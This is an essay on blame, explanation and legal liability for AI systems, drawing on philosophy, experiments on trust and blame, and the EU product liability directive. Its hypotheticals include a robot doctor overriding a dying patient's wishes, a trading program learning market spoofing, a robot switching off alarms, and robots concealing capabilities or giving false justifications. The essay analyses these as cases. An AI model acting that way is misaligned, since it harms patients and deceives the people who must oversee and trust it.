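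Other philosophers think that machines lack something more basic. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* holds that machines would not seem to be moral agents even if they could control their actions and know what they were doing. A critic of the talking robot doctor could say that it does not understand its reasons, since it could produce the sentence "I gave his wishes too little weight" without grasping why anybody's wishes matter. Cogley would reply that people also make many moral judgments without spelling out their reasons, as when they recoil at the thought of someone abusing a puppy. On this view, engineers could test for understanding, for example by checking whether the robot gives the next patient's wishes more weight. The test would not persuade anyone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness.

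The robot may also be unable to feel anything. Gogoshin discusses Dina Babushkina's objection that blaming robots leaves a "blame vacuum", because they cannot suffer from blame, feel guilty or be forgiven. Gogoshin replies that victims often get no satisfaction from human wrongdoers either, for instance because of addiction or mental disorder, and that institutions should step in for both. But people often think severe addiction or mental disorder makes someone less responsible, so the comparison could count against holding the robot responsible. Gogoshin also points out that someone can be responsible even if there is no point in blaming them. This is true of Martha in her coma, but she could have felt guilt when she committed the murder, whereas the robot never could.

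Finally, the robot has nothing to lose by apologising, whereas a doctor who admits a fatal misjudgment risks her licence, her colleagues' respect and her peace of mind. Similarly, Robert Sparrow argues that destroying a military robot could frustrate its goals but would not punish it unless it suffered in a way that mattered morally. If it could suffer like that, sending it to war in place of a human would still put a being that matters morally at risk.

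Cogley answers that people need the pain of guilt to improve, but a robot could improve without it. He thinks anyone who still wants the robot to suffer is being sadistic. This is a good reply to people who punish to reform wrongdoers, but it is unfair to retributivists, who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer and need not enjoy seeing them suffer. John's family might instead want his death to matter to whoever caused it. A robot could promise to treat the next patient differently, and keep that promise, without John's death mattering to it.

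### Owing someone an explanation

John's family can ask why he died without first settling any of this. Mark Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, starts from two conditions for responsibility that go back to Aristotle. The agent must control what she does and know what she is doing. Aristotle's examples of ignorance include not knowing one's instrument, which is the position of someone who relies on an opaque system. But Coeckelbergh thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to the people a decision affects. He calls them "responsibility patients" and argues that they can rightly demand reasons.

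One of his examples is a judge who keeps someone in prison for longer on the advice of an AI system but cannot explain the advice. She does not fully know what she is doing, and she cannot give the prisoner the explanation she owes him. If she studied the system but did not tell him what she learned, she would correct only the first failure.

Coeckelbergh therefore thinks that humans should aim to explain decisions to other humans, and that explainable AI is valuable because it helps them do so. They should find out what the people affected want to know and select what is relevant, but they do not have to describe everything that contributed to a decision. If those people cannot ask, someone else can ask for them, as a parent might for an infant. In high-frequency trading and some military systems, machines act too fast for anyone to ask why in time. Coeckelbergh thinks that society should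 consider whether to allow so much automation there.

He assumes that an AI system cannot be a responsible agent and says he does not argue for this. But the duty he describes does not depend on the assumption. The hospital chose to put the robot doctor at John's bedside and owes his family an explanation, whether or not Cogley is right that the robot could be responsible.

Zimmerman's criticism of answerability theories shows why the duty to explain is separate from the robot's moral standing. A person can owe an answer *to* somebody, but it makes no sense to call her "blameworthy to" somebody. An answer she owes is one she has yet to give, whereas blameworthiness concerns what she has already done. The same person is often in both positions, but not always. Martha is to blame for the murder but cannot explain it while she is in a coma, and a hospital might owe a family a full account of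 a death that was nobody's fault. So a hospital cannot refuse to explain John's death on the grounds that its robot is only a machine, and an articulate apology from the robot would not show that the robot was to blame.

The human who has to answer in the machine's place may still have trouble doing so. The judge could honestly say that she followed the system's advice because it had been right more often than her colleagues. That explains why she trusted the system, but it does not tell the prisoner why the system recommended a longer sentence for him.

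## Does explaining a decision change whom people blame?

Researchers in "explainable AI" try to build systems whose decisions are understandable to people like Coeckelbergh's judge. Many also expect explanations to help people assign responsibility, because people who can see how a decision came about can trace it to whoever designed the system or chose to use it. On this view, John's family would find it easier to blame the manufacturer or the hospital if they knew why the robot let him die.

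Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that explanations could draw attention away from the people behind a system, because a system that appears to give reasons may look like something people can blame. If so, a robot that meets Hu's condition by being able to communicate its reasons would be a better candidate for blame, but people could also more easily use it as a scapegoat.

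### How a machine could become a scapegoat

The argument is about post-hoc explanations. Lima and colleagues worry less about a simple formula that adds up an applicant's scores, because anyone can follow the whole calculation and see that somebody chose it.

One argument begins with Scanlon's account of blame, on which we respond to the reasons people acted on and to what those reasons mean for our relationship with them. Someone who asks why an algorithm turned her down expects to hear its reasons. If the algorithm gives bad ones, it seems to have done what a blameworthy person does. Lima and colleagues make a similar point about Shoemaker's answerability, which they take to depend on being able to cite the reasons for one's actions.

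This argument is about how algorithms appear, so it can hold even if they don't deserve blame or didn't act on the reasons they give. But Scanlon's account also suggests why people might not react this way, since it is hard to say what relationship a job applicant has with hiring software. She might treat its explanation as information about the company and direct her anger at the company instead.

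Lima and colleagues give two psychological reasons why people might blame a system more if it explains itself. The system may seem to have acted intentionally, since people explain intentional acts by citing beliefs and desires. It may also seem more capable. People tend to rely too much on systems that explain their recommendations, and if they think a system could have prevented a harm, they may blame it even for an accident.

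*REX* (2024), a study of robots that run into a problem and find their own way around it, provides some evidence for the point about intention. In about a quarter of the responses to robots that explained themselves, participants said the explanation gave useful background to what the robot was doing. According to the researchers, this helped people see the workaround as deliberate rather than as a malfunction. Participants also found detailed reasoning more helpful than a brief statement of the type of problem. However, the study measured trust and satisfaction, not blame. The robot that gave no explanation also did nothing about the problem, so comparing it with the others cannot separate the effect of explaining from the effect of trying to solve the problem.

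The second half of the scapegoat argument is that an explanation can shift blame onto the person a decision affects. Suppose a bank's system tells a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had offered more collateral. Supporters of such "counterfactual" explanations say they give people some control, because people can contest the decision or act differently next time. But others may then conclude that the refusal was partly her own doing, even though she may have no more collateral to offer and has no say in how the system weighs it. Similarly, the robot doctor might tell John's family that it would have resuscitated him if he had filed a particular form. Even if that were true, it would shift attention from the robot's decision to John's paperwork.

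Companies could take advantage of both effects. Lima and colleagues borrow the term "agency laundering" for using an algorithm to distance oneself from a morally suspect decision. A system's designers choose what its explanations contain, so they could emphasise the algorithm's judgment or the applicant's shortcomings and leave out their own choices. They could also cite the explanations as proof that stricter regulation is unnecessary.

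### Three experiments with Taylor

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three online studies, with 1,153 participants in total, of whether explaining an AI system's decision changes whom people blame. In the first, 209 people read about Systemy, a technology firm whose AI system rejects Taylor, a junior software developer. Some participants read that the system gave no explanation. Others read that it rejected her because she lacked the necessary experience, or because she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the system, its developer and the firm using it deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6.

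The second study, with 406 participants, used a scenario set in a hospital emergency room. Taylor arrives after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm, and an AI system classifies her as non-critical. Depending on the version, the system gives no reason, or its stated reason is that she has no pre-existing conditions or that she is a woman. After eight hours, either a doctor sees her and prescribes medication, or she has a heart attack and dies.

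The third study had 538 participants and more versions of the hospital story. Taylor was either a woman or an African American person, with symptoms of either a heart attack or kidney failure. The researchers added race and kidney disease because a hospital would be unlikely to admit to the kind of discrimination in the earlier stories, whereas doctors may in fact use race in decisions about kidney disease. Participants found explanations based on race about as unfair as those based on sex.

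The table shows how much of the variation in blame each factor accounted for once the other factors were set aside. The researchers treat 2% as a small effect and 6% as a medium one.

| Target of blame | Explanation, study 1 | Explanation, study 2 | Explanation, study 3 | Patient's death, study 2 | Patient's death, study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 1% (not significant) | 2% | 0% (not significant) | 2% | 4% |
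| Developer | 17% | 6% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| Firm or hospital using it | 8% | 2% | 1% | 7% | 8% |

When the researchers combined the three studies, an ordinary explanation, such as Taylor's lack of experience, made no difference to how much participants blamed anyone. A discriminatory explanation increased blame for developers most and for users somewhat less, but its combined effect on blame for the AI system was close to zero.

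Taylor's death had its largest effect on how much people blamed the hospital. Lima and colleagues suggest that people may blame each party for what it can control. A developer can influence what a system takes into account, while a hospital decides whether to use it on patients who might die.

Participants also explained their ratings of the AI system in writing. Those who wrote that the system had made the decision or was to blame gave it about 1.8 points more blame than other participants did, after allowing for the other kinds of comment. Those who rejected the idea of blaming software gave it about 1.4 points less. A statistical model that included the comments accounted for 44% of the variation in blame for the system, compared with 3% for a model without them. Lima and colleagues conclude that how much people blame a machine depends mainly on whether they think machines can be blamed.

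The comments are weaker evidence for this than they look from the figures. Participants wrote them to justify their ratings, so it is not surprising that those who wrote "the system is to blame" had also blamed the system in their ratings. In the third study, the researchers tried to directly change how autonomous people thought the machine was by telling some participants that it had learned which patients to prioritise without explicit rules. This had little effect, so the researchers could not tell whether changing that belief would change blame.

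### Neither prediction quite survives

The results count against the first half of the scapegoat argument. Explanations did not make participants blame the machine more, and participants who considered it blameworthy blamed its developer slightly more than others did. They seem to have blamed the machine without blaming anyone else less. Participants also expected people to take more responsibility than the machine for getting decisions right. In the first study, they rated this obligation at 2.7 for the AI system, 4.1 for its developer and 4.0 for the firm.

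Explaining the decision increased blame for the developer or the firm only when the explanation revealed discrimination. Telling participants about Taylor's lack of experience did not have this effect. The results therefore give supporters of explainable AI little evidence that explanations in general help people trace decisions to humans.

The discriminatory explanation is an important exception, though. Participants learned from it what kind of wrong had occurred, and they blamed people for that wrong. This is close to what supporters of explainable AI hope for, but it depends on the company publishing an explanation it has strong reasons to withhold.

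The studies also left much of the argument untested. Nobody asked participants how much they blamed Taylor, so the results don't show whether explanations shift blame to the people a decision affects. No version included a company that emphasized the algorithm's role to protect itself. The first study was designed to detect only medium-sized differences. The combined analysis is more sensitive but could still have missed a small effect of ordinary explanations.

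By contrast, Lima and colleagues report that an older experiment by Kim and Hinds (2006) found that people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained why it had made a mistake. This can be true even if explanations made no difference in Taylor's case. If a hospital robot delivers medicine to the wrong ward, a visitor might assume that the nurse gave it the wrong address. Once the robot says that it misread a sign, the visitor no longer has that reason to blame her. The firm that rejected Taylor faced no such suspicion, because participants already knew that it had chosen to let an AI system make the decision.

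### Naming the norm

Taylor's rejection required no moral defence if she lacked the experience for the job. John's death is harder to defend because the robot broke the norm that doctors should respect their patients' wishes, while perhaps upholding another. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* (Phillips and Malle, 2025) examines what a robot should say in such conflicts. It distinguishes a mere explanation, which gives the robot's reason for acting, from a justification, which also names the norm or value the act upheld. "I withheld treatment because he had a 0.1% chance of living another week" would be an explanation. Adding "and a doctor should not prolong suffering for so little" would make it a justification.

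In three experiments with 3,596 participants, justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored trust in the robot more than mere explanations did. They helped even when participants disagreed with what the robot had done. Phillips and Malle argue that people judge two things at once, blaming the robot for the particular act but giving it credit for being generally able to make trustworthy decisions. John's family might still think the robot should have resuscitated him, yet prefer it to one that could cite only a probability.

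The finding fits the Path Model of Blame, in which good reasons reduce blame. But giving a reason for a choice does not always fully repair trust. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) had participants run into a hazard on a mission with a human or robot partner. The partner then said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Saying it had missed the threat repaired every aspect of trust the researchers measured, but saying it had chosen the risky route repaired only trust in the partner's ability, not in its benevolence or integrity. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

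*Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* reports even smaller effects. A robot did something morally ambiguous and explained itself by appealing to its own interests, other people's interests, what was good, what was logical or what was normal. Among participants who watched it on video, the type of explanation made no significant difference to moral judgments or trust. The one notable exception among those who met it in person was that, when the behaviour concerned liberty or oppression, they held the robot less responsible if it said that it was doing what was normal.

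Research on repairing trust is similarly mixed. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which a robot repeatedly let people down and then apologised, denied the problem, made a promise or explained itself. None of these responses fully restored trust. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compares explanation with apology, denial, silence and compensation, and recommends compensation. That is a sensible remedy for a spoiled task, but it could not restore what John's family lost.

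### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in what people learned from the explanation. Employers often turn down applicants who lack experience, so participants who got no explanation from the system may have assumed a similar reason. People can learn something they had not considered from a justification, such as a duty that conflicted with the one the robot broke. They can also learn something unwelcome. Participants whose partner put the mission first learned that it had knowingly risked their safety. The partner that missed the threat also put participants in danger, but it had not decided that the danger was worth it. An appeal to what is "logical" or "good" may be too vague to give people much information of either kind.

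The machines also differed. Taylor's story involved software, its developer and an organisation that had chosen to use it, and participants rated all three. Phillips and Malle were interested in robots that take on social roles, which people may be more willing to treat as decision-makers. But people sometimes think that someone else was involved in what a robot did. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* asked people about several kinds of deception, including robots that conceal what they can do. Participants found this "hidden state" deception the hardest to justify, and it was the kind for which they most often said that somebody other than the robot was involved. If a robot secretly films a house guest, for example, people might suspect that someone else wanted the film.

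The last difference is in what the researchers measured. Trust is largely about what an agent will do next, while blame is about what it did. You can trust a colleague more after she admits to a hard decision and defends it, and still blame her for it. If people disapprove less of a robot, they might be blaming the manufacturer instead, or they might have decided that nobody did anything very bad. To test the scapegoat argument properly, researchers would have to vary the robot's justification and then ask how much people blame the robot, its developer, the organisation using it and the person it harmed.

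### Convincing but false

If justifications reduce disapproval, companies will want to use them. Suppose the manufacturer of the robot doctor tests ten statements on focus groups and has its robots give whichever one reduces disapproval most. The robot would tell John's family that a doctor should not prolong a dying man's suffering, whatever its motivating reason had been, so the statement would be no evidence of that reason.

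A robot's justification could be useful even if it misstates the robot's reasons. When the robot justifies an act, it claims that the act upheld a norm and implies that it acted in order to uphold that norm. John's family can check the first claim without relying on the robot, by asking another doctor how much pain resuscitation would have caused and whether a drug could have relieved it. If the pain really was severe enough to outweigh John's wishes, they could follow Scanlon and stop calling the act wrong. But if the robot was only trying to save money, they would be mistaken to think better of it.

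They would be even more mistaken to trust the robot, since it might abandon a comfortable patient whose care was expensive. Phillips and Malle found that justifications help restore trust, so a false justification may do the most harm by restoring trust that is undeserved.

*When AI advice agrees or disagrees with human judgment* reports four experiments on a closely related problem with people in physical education. Participants trusted an AI adviser less when it disagreed with them, but the drop was smaller if it gave a rationale. The study had no independent measure of whether the advice was right, so, according to its conclusion, the remaining trust could have been appropriate or excessive. To find out which, researchers would need to give good and bad advice equally persuasive rationales and see whether people could tell the good advice from the bad.

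A company that wants to keep its customers' trust may also be tempted to describe a choice as an error. In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, "I failed to detect the threat" worked better than "I put the mission first". A hospital might prefer to tell John's family that its robot missed his collapse rather than that it wanted his organs. Admitting a fault could be expensive in court, but the hospital would avoid an argument about what its robots value.

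Lima and colleagues (2022) recommend that explanations should not emphasise the algorithm's role as an agent, and that developers should test them on the people who will receive them. For John's family, this might mean replacing "the robot judged that treatment would do more harm than good" with "we designed the robot to compare the benefits to all patients, and it gave three other people's need for organs more weight than your father's wishes". The second version tells the family that the designers chose what the robot would compare. Testing could show whether families understand this, but a company could use the same tests to find the wording that makes them least angry. The tests would therefore need to measure whether people understand the explanation correctly, as well as how they feel.

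### Beyond short stories

Most of this evidence comes from people who read or watched an account of something that had happened to a stranger, such as Taylor's story, which takes a minute to read. The participants also had little reason to doubt the system's explanation, whereas a grieving family might suspect that the hospital had written it. The experiments do not show whether people who are personally affected would care more about an explanation than online participants do, or be less willing to accept one.

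The few studies in more realistic settings suggest that the source of a justification matters. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants received advice from either a human or a robot. Both groups struggled with the same conflict between saving the most lives and keeping to moral principles, but those advised by the robot often questioned whether it understood morality. One wrote that it "only sees the end goal". Some agreed with the robot's advice but gave it no credit, and nobody reported following it blindly. Those who complied gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

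These participants were deciding whether to take advice, not whom to blame for a death, so the study is only indirect evidence about John's family. But it suggests that people may accept a robot's reason because they already find it convincing, while still doubting that the robot understands it. A justification could then make them think better of the decision without making them see the robot as accountable for it.

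The experiments also leave out the competing explanations that follow a real death. The manufacturer might blame the hospital's settings, the hospital might blame the robot's training, and the family's lawyer would offer another account. Taylor's story had at most one explanation, and nobody in it disputed the system's account.

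## Who answers when the machine cannot?

If the manufacturer and the hospital blame each other for John's death, one of them may be dodging responsibility, or perhaps nobody did anything bad enough to deserve blame. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the second case would become more common as machines learned for themselves. He thought a person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it and can roughly predict its behaviour. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

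In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener (2024) thinks there are too many responsible people rather than too few. On his view, someone is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if she was not at fault. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. They can demand his side of the story, even if all he can say is that he took every care and still failed.

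Kiener supports this with an idea from John Gardner. A parent who cannot take her children to the beach today still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. Similarly, the driver failed to keep the child safe, and answering to the parents is part of the next best thing. If the lorry had driven itself, Kiener would look to the engineers who wrote its software, the team that tested it, the compliance officers, the designers of its warning display and the person using it.

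The two views conflict less than they seem to. Kiener is asking who owes an answer, and a dozen people might owe John's family one without any of them deserving blame. He also says that an answer need not be a detailed explanation. The family could therefore hear all twelve people sincerely describe how carefully they had worked and still not know why the robot let John die.

### Herbert and April

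Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith (2022) want there to be somebody whom the victim can fairly blame, and they think this requires machines that give reasons. In their example, Herbert is a human resources manager whose company uses software to rank job applicants. April, a Black woman, applies for a management position, and the software gives her a low rank because of her race and sex. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

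1. When a decision wrongs someone, a person should be responsible for it.
2. This often requires a human to make the decision, with the software only advising.
3. A human is responsible for a decision only if she is in a position to know what she is doing.
4. A human who cannot tell why the software gave its advice may not be in that position.
5. So the software's advice should come with an explanation, ideally one that gives its reasons.

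They defend the first step in two ways. First, Herbert will be more careful if April can blame him for a bad decision. Second, people built and used the system that harmed April, so she has a claim that the victim of a natural disaster lacks. It seems unjust if she has nobody to be angry with.

April could instead blame the developers, but many people may have contributed to the software without being able to foresee how it would rank her. It might even be the least biased hiring software anyone could have built, in which case building it was not wrong. Baum and colleagues therefore prefer a human decision-maker, although they accept exceptions such as a self-driving car that is about to crash and has no time to explain the situation to its passenger and hand over the wheel. They also look for an individual to blame, whereas April might be content to blame the company.

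The third step applies to Herbert as it did to the person whose light switch burned her neighbour. He knows he is rejecting April, but not that he is discriminating against her. If an independent body accredited the software, he may not be to blame for his ignorance either.

Putting Herbert in this position risks making him what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The argument implies that he is not responsible if he gets no explanation, which partly protects him. But a company could give him an explanation and only two minutes to read each application. He would then look responsible without having had a real chance to disagree.

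### When Herbert disagrees with the software

Herbert may need only a list of the inputs that most affected the software's ranking to discover that it discriminates. If the list includes April's race, he has found the discrimination. If it includes her university, her hobbies and her postcode, he may notice that the university is historically Black and that most people in her neighbourhood are Black. He can then check how the software ranked similar applicants. This is only a causal explanation, but it may be enough to establish direct discrimination, as in the swimming-pool case, *James v Eastleigh*.

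Baum and colleagues' case for reasons depends more on cases where Herbert and the software disagree. Suppose he has read the applications himself and put April in his top three, but the software has not. She has relevant experience and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a foreign language and has worked abroad. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, and he knows that the software sometimes sees patterns he misses and sometimes has hidden biases. He cannot tell which has happened here. Baum and colleagues conclude that his decision will be arbitrary whether he keeps April or drops her.

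The company gains from paying for the software only if Herbert sometimes follows advice he didn't already agree with, so it doesn't help to reply that such disagreements are rare.

A list of inputs would not help Herbert much. Suppose it shows that April's grades, languages and experience had the most influence. Herbert thinks these all count in her favour, so he may conclude that the software is broken. A reason explanation might show him that applicants with this combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs. He had not thought of that, and he can now ask April how long she means to stay, or decide that two years of her work would be worth having.

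The explanation also has to include the role each consideration played. In another version of the story, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The software's explanation might be that it would have recommended her without the bribe. This leaves open whether the bribe merely cancelled the credit for her degree or also counted against her as a sign of poor character. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, particularly if April knew nothing about the bribe. Herbert, who has low standards in this version, counts the bribe in her favour because it suggests a rich and well-connected family.

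Baum and colleagues distinguish disagreements of fact, such as whether April has the experience she claims, from disagreements of relation, such as what the bribe is a reason for or how strong a reason it is. Herbert can settle the first kind by checking her references. For the second kind, he has to compare the criteria the software applies with his own, which he can do only if somebody tells him what the software's criteria are.

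### Is a good record enough?

Herbert could also look up how often the software had been right when it disagreed with him in the past. If it had been right 70 times out of 100, following it again would hardly be arbitrary.

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, discusses Scott Robbins's argument that only decisions with serious effects need explanations, and that needing explanations makes machine learning pointless for those decisions. Robbins reasons that anyone who can judge whether the software's reasons are good must already know which reasons are good, so she could write them down as rules and use a simple program instead. Buijsman replies that people can often judge what they cannot write down. Most of us can tell whether somebody is driving well, but nobody has managed to reduce good driving to a list of rules.

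Alex London compares opaque software to medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and trusting plausible theories over clinical trials has sometimes harmed patients. Buijsman answers that a doctor who prescribes lithium can still explain her decision by saying that the drug has helped patients with similar symptoms. But Herbert can say something similar about the software, as could Coeckelbergh's judge, and April still would not know why she was rejected. Buijsman's better point is that hiring software, unlike a drug, takes over part of the decision, and we normally expect people to give reasons for that part.

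Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma think that reliability is what justifies trust, and that explanations lead to a regress. If a tool explains the software's decision, Herbert needs grounds for trusting the tool, and then grounds for trusting those. Buijsman thinks the regress stops, because some tools correctly report part of a system's behaviour by design. A counterfactual tool, for example, can find a small change that alters the output. He concedes that tools that explain a complicated system by building a simpler imitation of it are much harder to check. Baum and colleagues face this difficulty, because they suggest using that kind of tool to produce reason explanations.

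Maya Krishnan argues that other methods can achieve most of what people want from explanations. Statistical tests can reveal discrimination, and a warning system can flag applicants who are unlike anyone in the training data. When Herbert and the software disagree, it may be enough to know which indicators each used. Buijsman agrees with much of this but thinks it isn't enough when both used the same indicators and reached different conclusions, since Herbert would then need to know which had used them better. He thinks whether explanations are necessary depends on the stakes and on how well people can catch mistakes without them.

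Relying on a record is also a problem because somebody has to know the right answers to count them. A hospital can check a cancer diagnosis against a biopsy. Herbert's company finds out how well its employees perform, but it never learns how well the people it rejected would have done, so the figure of 70 out of 100 would be hard to obtain. In John's case there may be nothing to check, because no later test could show whether three people's need for organs outweighed his wish for treatment. A robot could build up a record of being right about such questions only by agreeing with somebody's moral opinion.

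### Software that has no reasons

A sceptic could agree that Herbert needs the software's reasons but deny that the software has any. Baum and colleagues accept that a system might solve its task without anything resembling reasoning inside it, much as a person can ride a bicycle without being able to say how. Even if the system has reasons, they might be impossible to find or too complicated for people to understand.

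Their reply relies on a loose definition of a reason, in which information counts as a reason if it plays the right role in determining the output. Even when no information plays that role, they think somebody could interpret the software's behaviour from outside and state the reasons that would make sense of it. People's explanations of their own actions also simplify what happened in their brains.

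This is a reasonable answer for some purposes. If an outside interpreter suggests that April may leave quickly, Herbert can consider the point on its merits, as he could if a colleague had raised it. But he also wants to know whether the software detected something he missed. If it actually ranked April low because of her postcode, thinking about staff turnover will not tell him whether to trust the ranking. So even Herbert needs the explanation to be faithful, and in the experiments on models' explanations of their own decisions, some explanations misled every predictor who used them.

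April needs faithfulness even more, because she is asking what happened to her application. An interpretation that merely makes sense of the ranking could hide the discrimination she suspects.

### When the law looks for a state of mind

Courts must decide cases before philosophers settle whether software has reasons. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the lawyer Yavar Bathaee argued that opaque systems undermine intent and causation, two of the tests courts use most.

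Some offences require intent. Suppose a trading program places large orders for a share and cancels them before anybody can accept. In the United States, this is the offence of spoofing if the trader already intended to cancel the orders when placing them. Prosecutors can read a human trader's messages and ask what she stood to gain. The program has no messages, and its developers may have told it only to make money. If they had no idea that it would learn to place false orders, nobody seems to have had the required intent.

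The other is causation. Before holding someone liable for carelessness, courts usually ask whether a reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of harm. The less predictable a program is, the more easily its developers can say they could not have foreseen what it did. Bathaee proposed a sliding scale rather than holding developers liable for everything. Courts would relax their usual tests for systems that are harder to understand and work with less supervision, and look more closely at whether it was careless to put such a system to use.

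Bathaee's argument about intent is weaker than it was in 2018, because investigators can now run experiments on an opaque program. They could run the trading program in a simulated market where it cannot cancel orders. If it stops placing large orders, it was placing them in order to cancel them, at least in the sense of intention that Ward and colleagues define. But this would be the program's intention, not a human's. *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Asaro, 2016) identifies this as half of the difficulty, since such systems act in the world but the law cannot hold them liable. The other half is that they are unpredictable.

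Asaro considers treating an advanced AI system like a dangerous animal. Someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for any harm it does if it escapes, however good the cage was. Hu's tiger does no wrong, but its keeper is still liable, and a court can decide this without considering the tiger's reasons. Asaro worries that such strict liability could discourage useful inventions, since only large companies might be able to bear the risk. Strict liability also doesn't define how far a machine is an agent.

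### Proving a defect instead

The European Union has extended a milder form of strict liability to software. Its *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products, including AI systems. As Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains, the victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold.

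This deals with part of Matthias's problem. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from software it still controls. The directive also makes the difference between a malfunction and a choice less important, because a robot that has learned to switch off ward alarms is unsafe whether or not we say it chose to.

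A victim may still be unable to prove a defect in a system that nobody can follow, so the directive adds several aids:

- **Disclosure.** If the victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), it can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form.
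- **Presumed defect.** Mondaq lists three situations in which courts presume a defect: the defendant refuses to disclose evidence, the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or it obviously malfunctions in normal use.
- **Presumed causation.** If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, courts presume that the defect caused it.
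- **Excessive difficulty.** Courts can presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, and the victim shows that they are likely.

The last of these presumptions is the directive's closest thing to a rule about machines that cannot explain themselves. The preamble gives the example of a causal link that a victim could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. She does not have to explain those workings to show that the link is difficult to prove. Lawyers at Freshfields think the rule is remarkably generous to claimants, and worry that courts will call a case too complex when they could have examined the evidence. But the defendant can rebut all these presumptions.

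Suppose a patient dies because the ward robot switched off her alarm. Her family can show that the alarm was off and that the robot had been beside it. If the manufacturer refuses to hand over the training records, the court will presume a defect. If it hands over millions of numbers that nobody can interpret, the family can argue that proof is excessively difficult and that a defect is likely. Either way, the family does not have to prove why the robot switched off the alarm.

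John's family would find the directive much less useful. They complain that the robot overrode his wishes, but the directive compensates damage such as death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and lost property or data. The manufacturer could answer a claim about his death by pointing out that he had a 99.9% chance of dying within the week anyway, so a presumption that the robot caused his death would do little to help the family.

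April would probably get nothing from the directive either, because losing the chance of a job is not on the list. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes a similar point about people who lose money through an AI agent. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped some of these victims, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

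April could use discrimination law, which has dealt for decades with decision-makers who give no reasons. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, employees could not tell how their company had calculated their wages. The EU's Court of Justice held that if women could show that they earned less on average across a large group, the employer had to prove that the pay system did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected applicant asked whether the company had hired somebody else and on what grounds. The court held that she had no right to this information, but that the company's refusal to give any could count as evidence of discrimination. April could make the same argument if Herbert's company refused to say anything about its software.

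### Which countries are ready?

EU governments had to write the product liability directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive was originally going to cover products that came onto the market after that date, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after 8 December. Older products remain under the old rules, so when a robot is sold matters more than when it hurts somebody.

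Less than four months before the deadline, a Reed Smith survey found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany published its law on 27 October. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will be able to order disclosure from the defendant and from outsiders such as suppliers and software companies. An independent expert can examine source code or training data without the other side seeing it, at least at first. A refusal to disclose leads to the presumption of a defect only when the defendant refuses, though a court can penalise outsiders in other ways.

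Other countries were still far behind in the final week. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft law, although the government said it would meet the deadline. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported the same day that Austria's government had consulted on a draft but had not yet put a bill before parliament. A directive does not by itself create duties between private parties, so a family in a country that misses the deadline may for now have to sue a manufacturer under the old law.

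National laws may also differ on how hard a case must be before a court helps the victim. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could conflict with the directive. Britain has not yet changed its law. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products, and its consultation runs until January 2027.

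### A right to an explanation

Product liability can give victims money without telling them why the machine acted. Two other EU rules give people a right to ask.

The older one is in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. People subject to certain fully automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's credit insufficient.

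The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough. It might be enough to say how far a change in the personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which decides what the customer may see.

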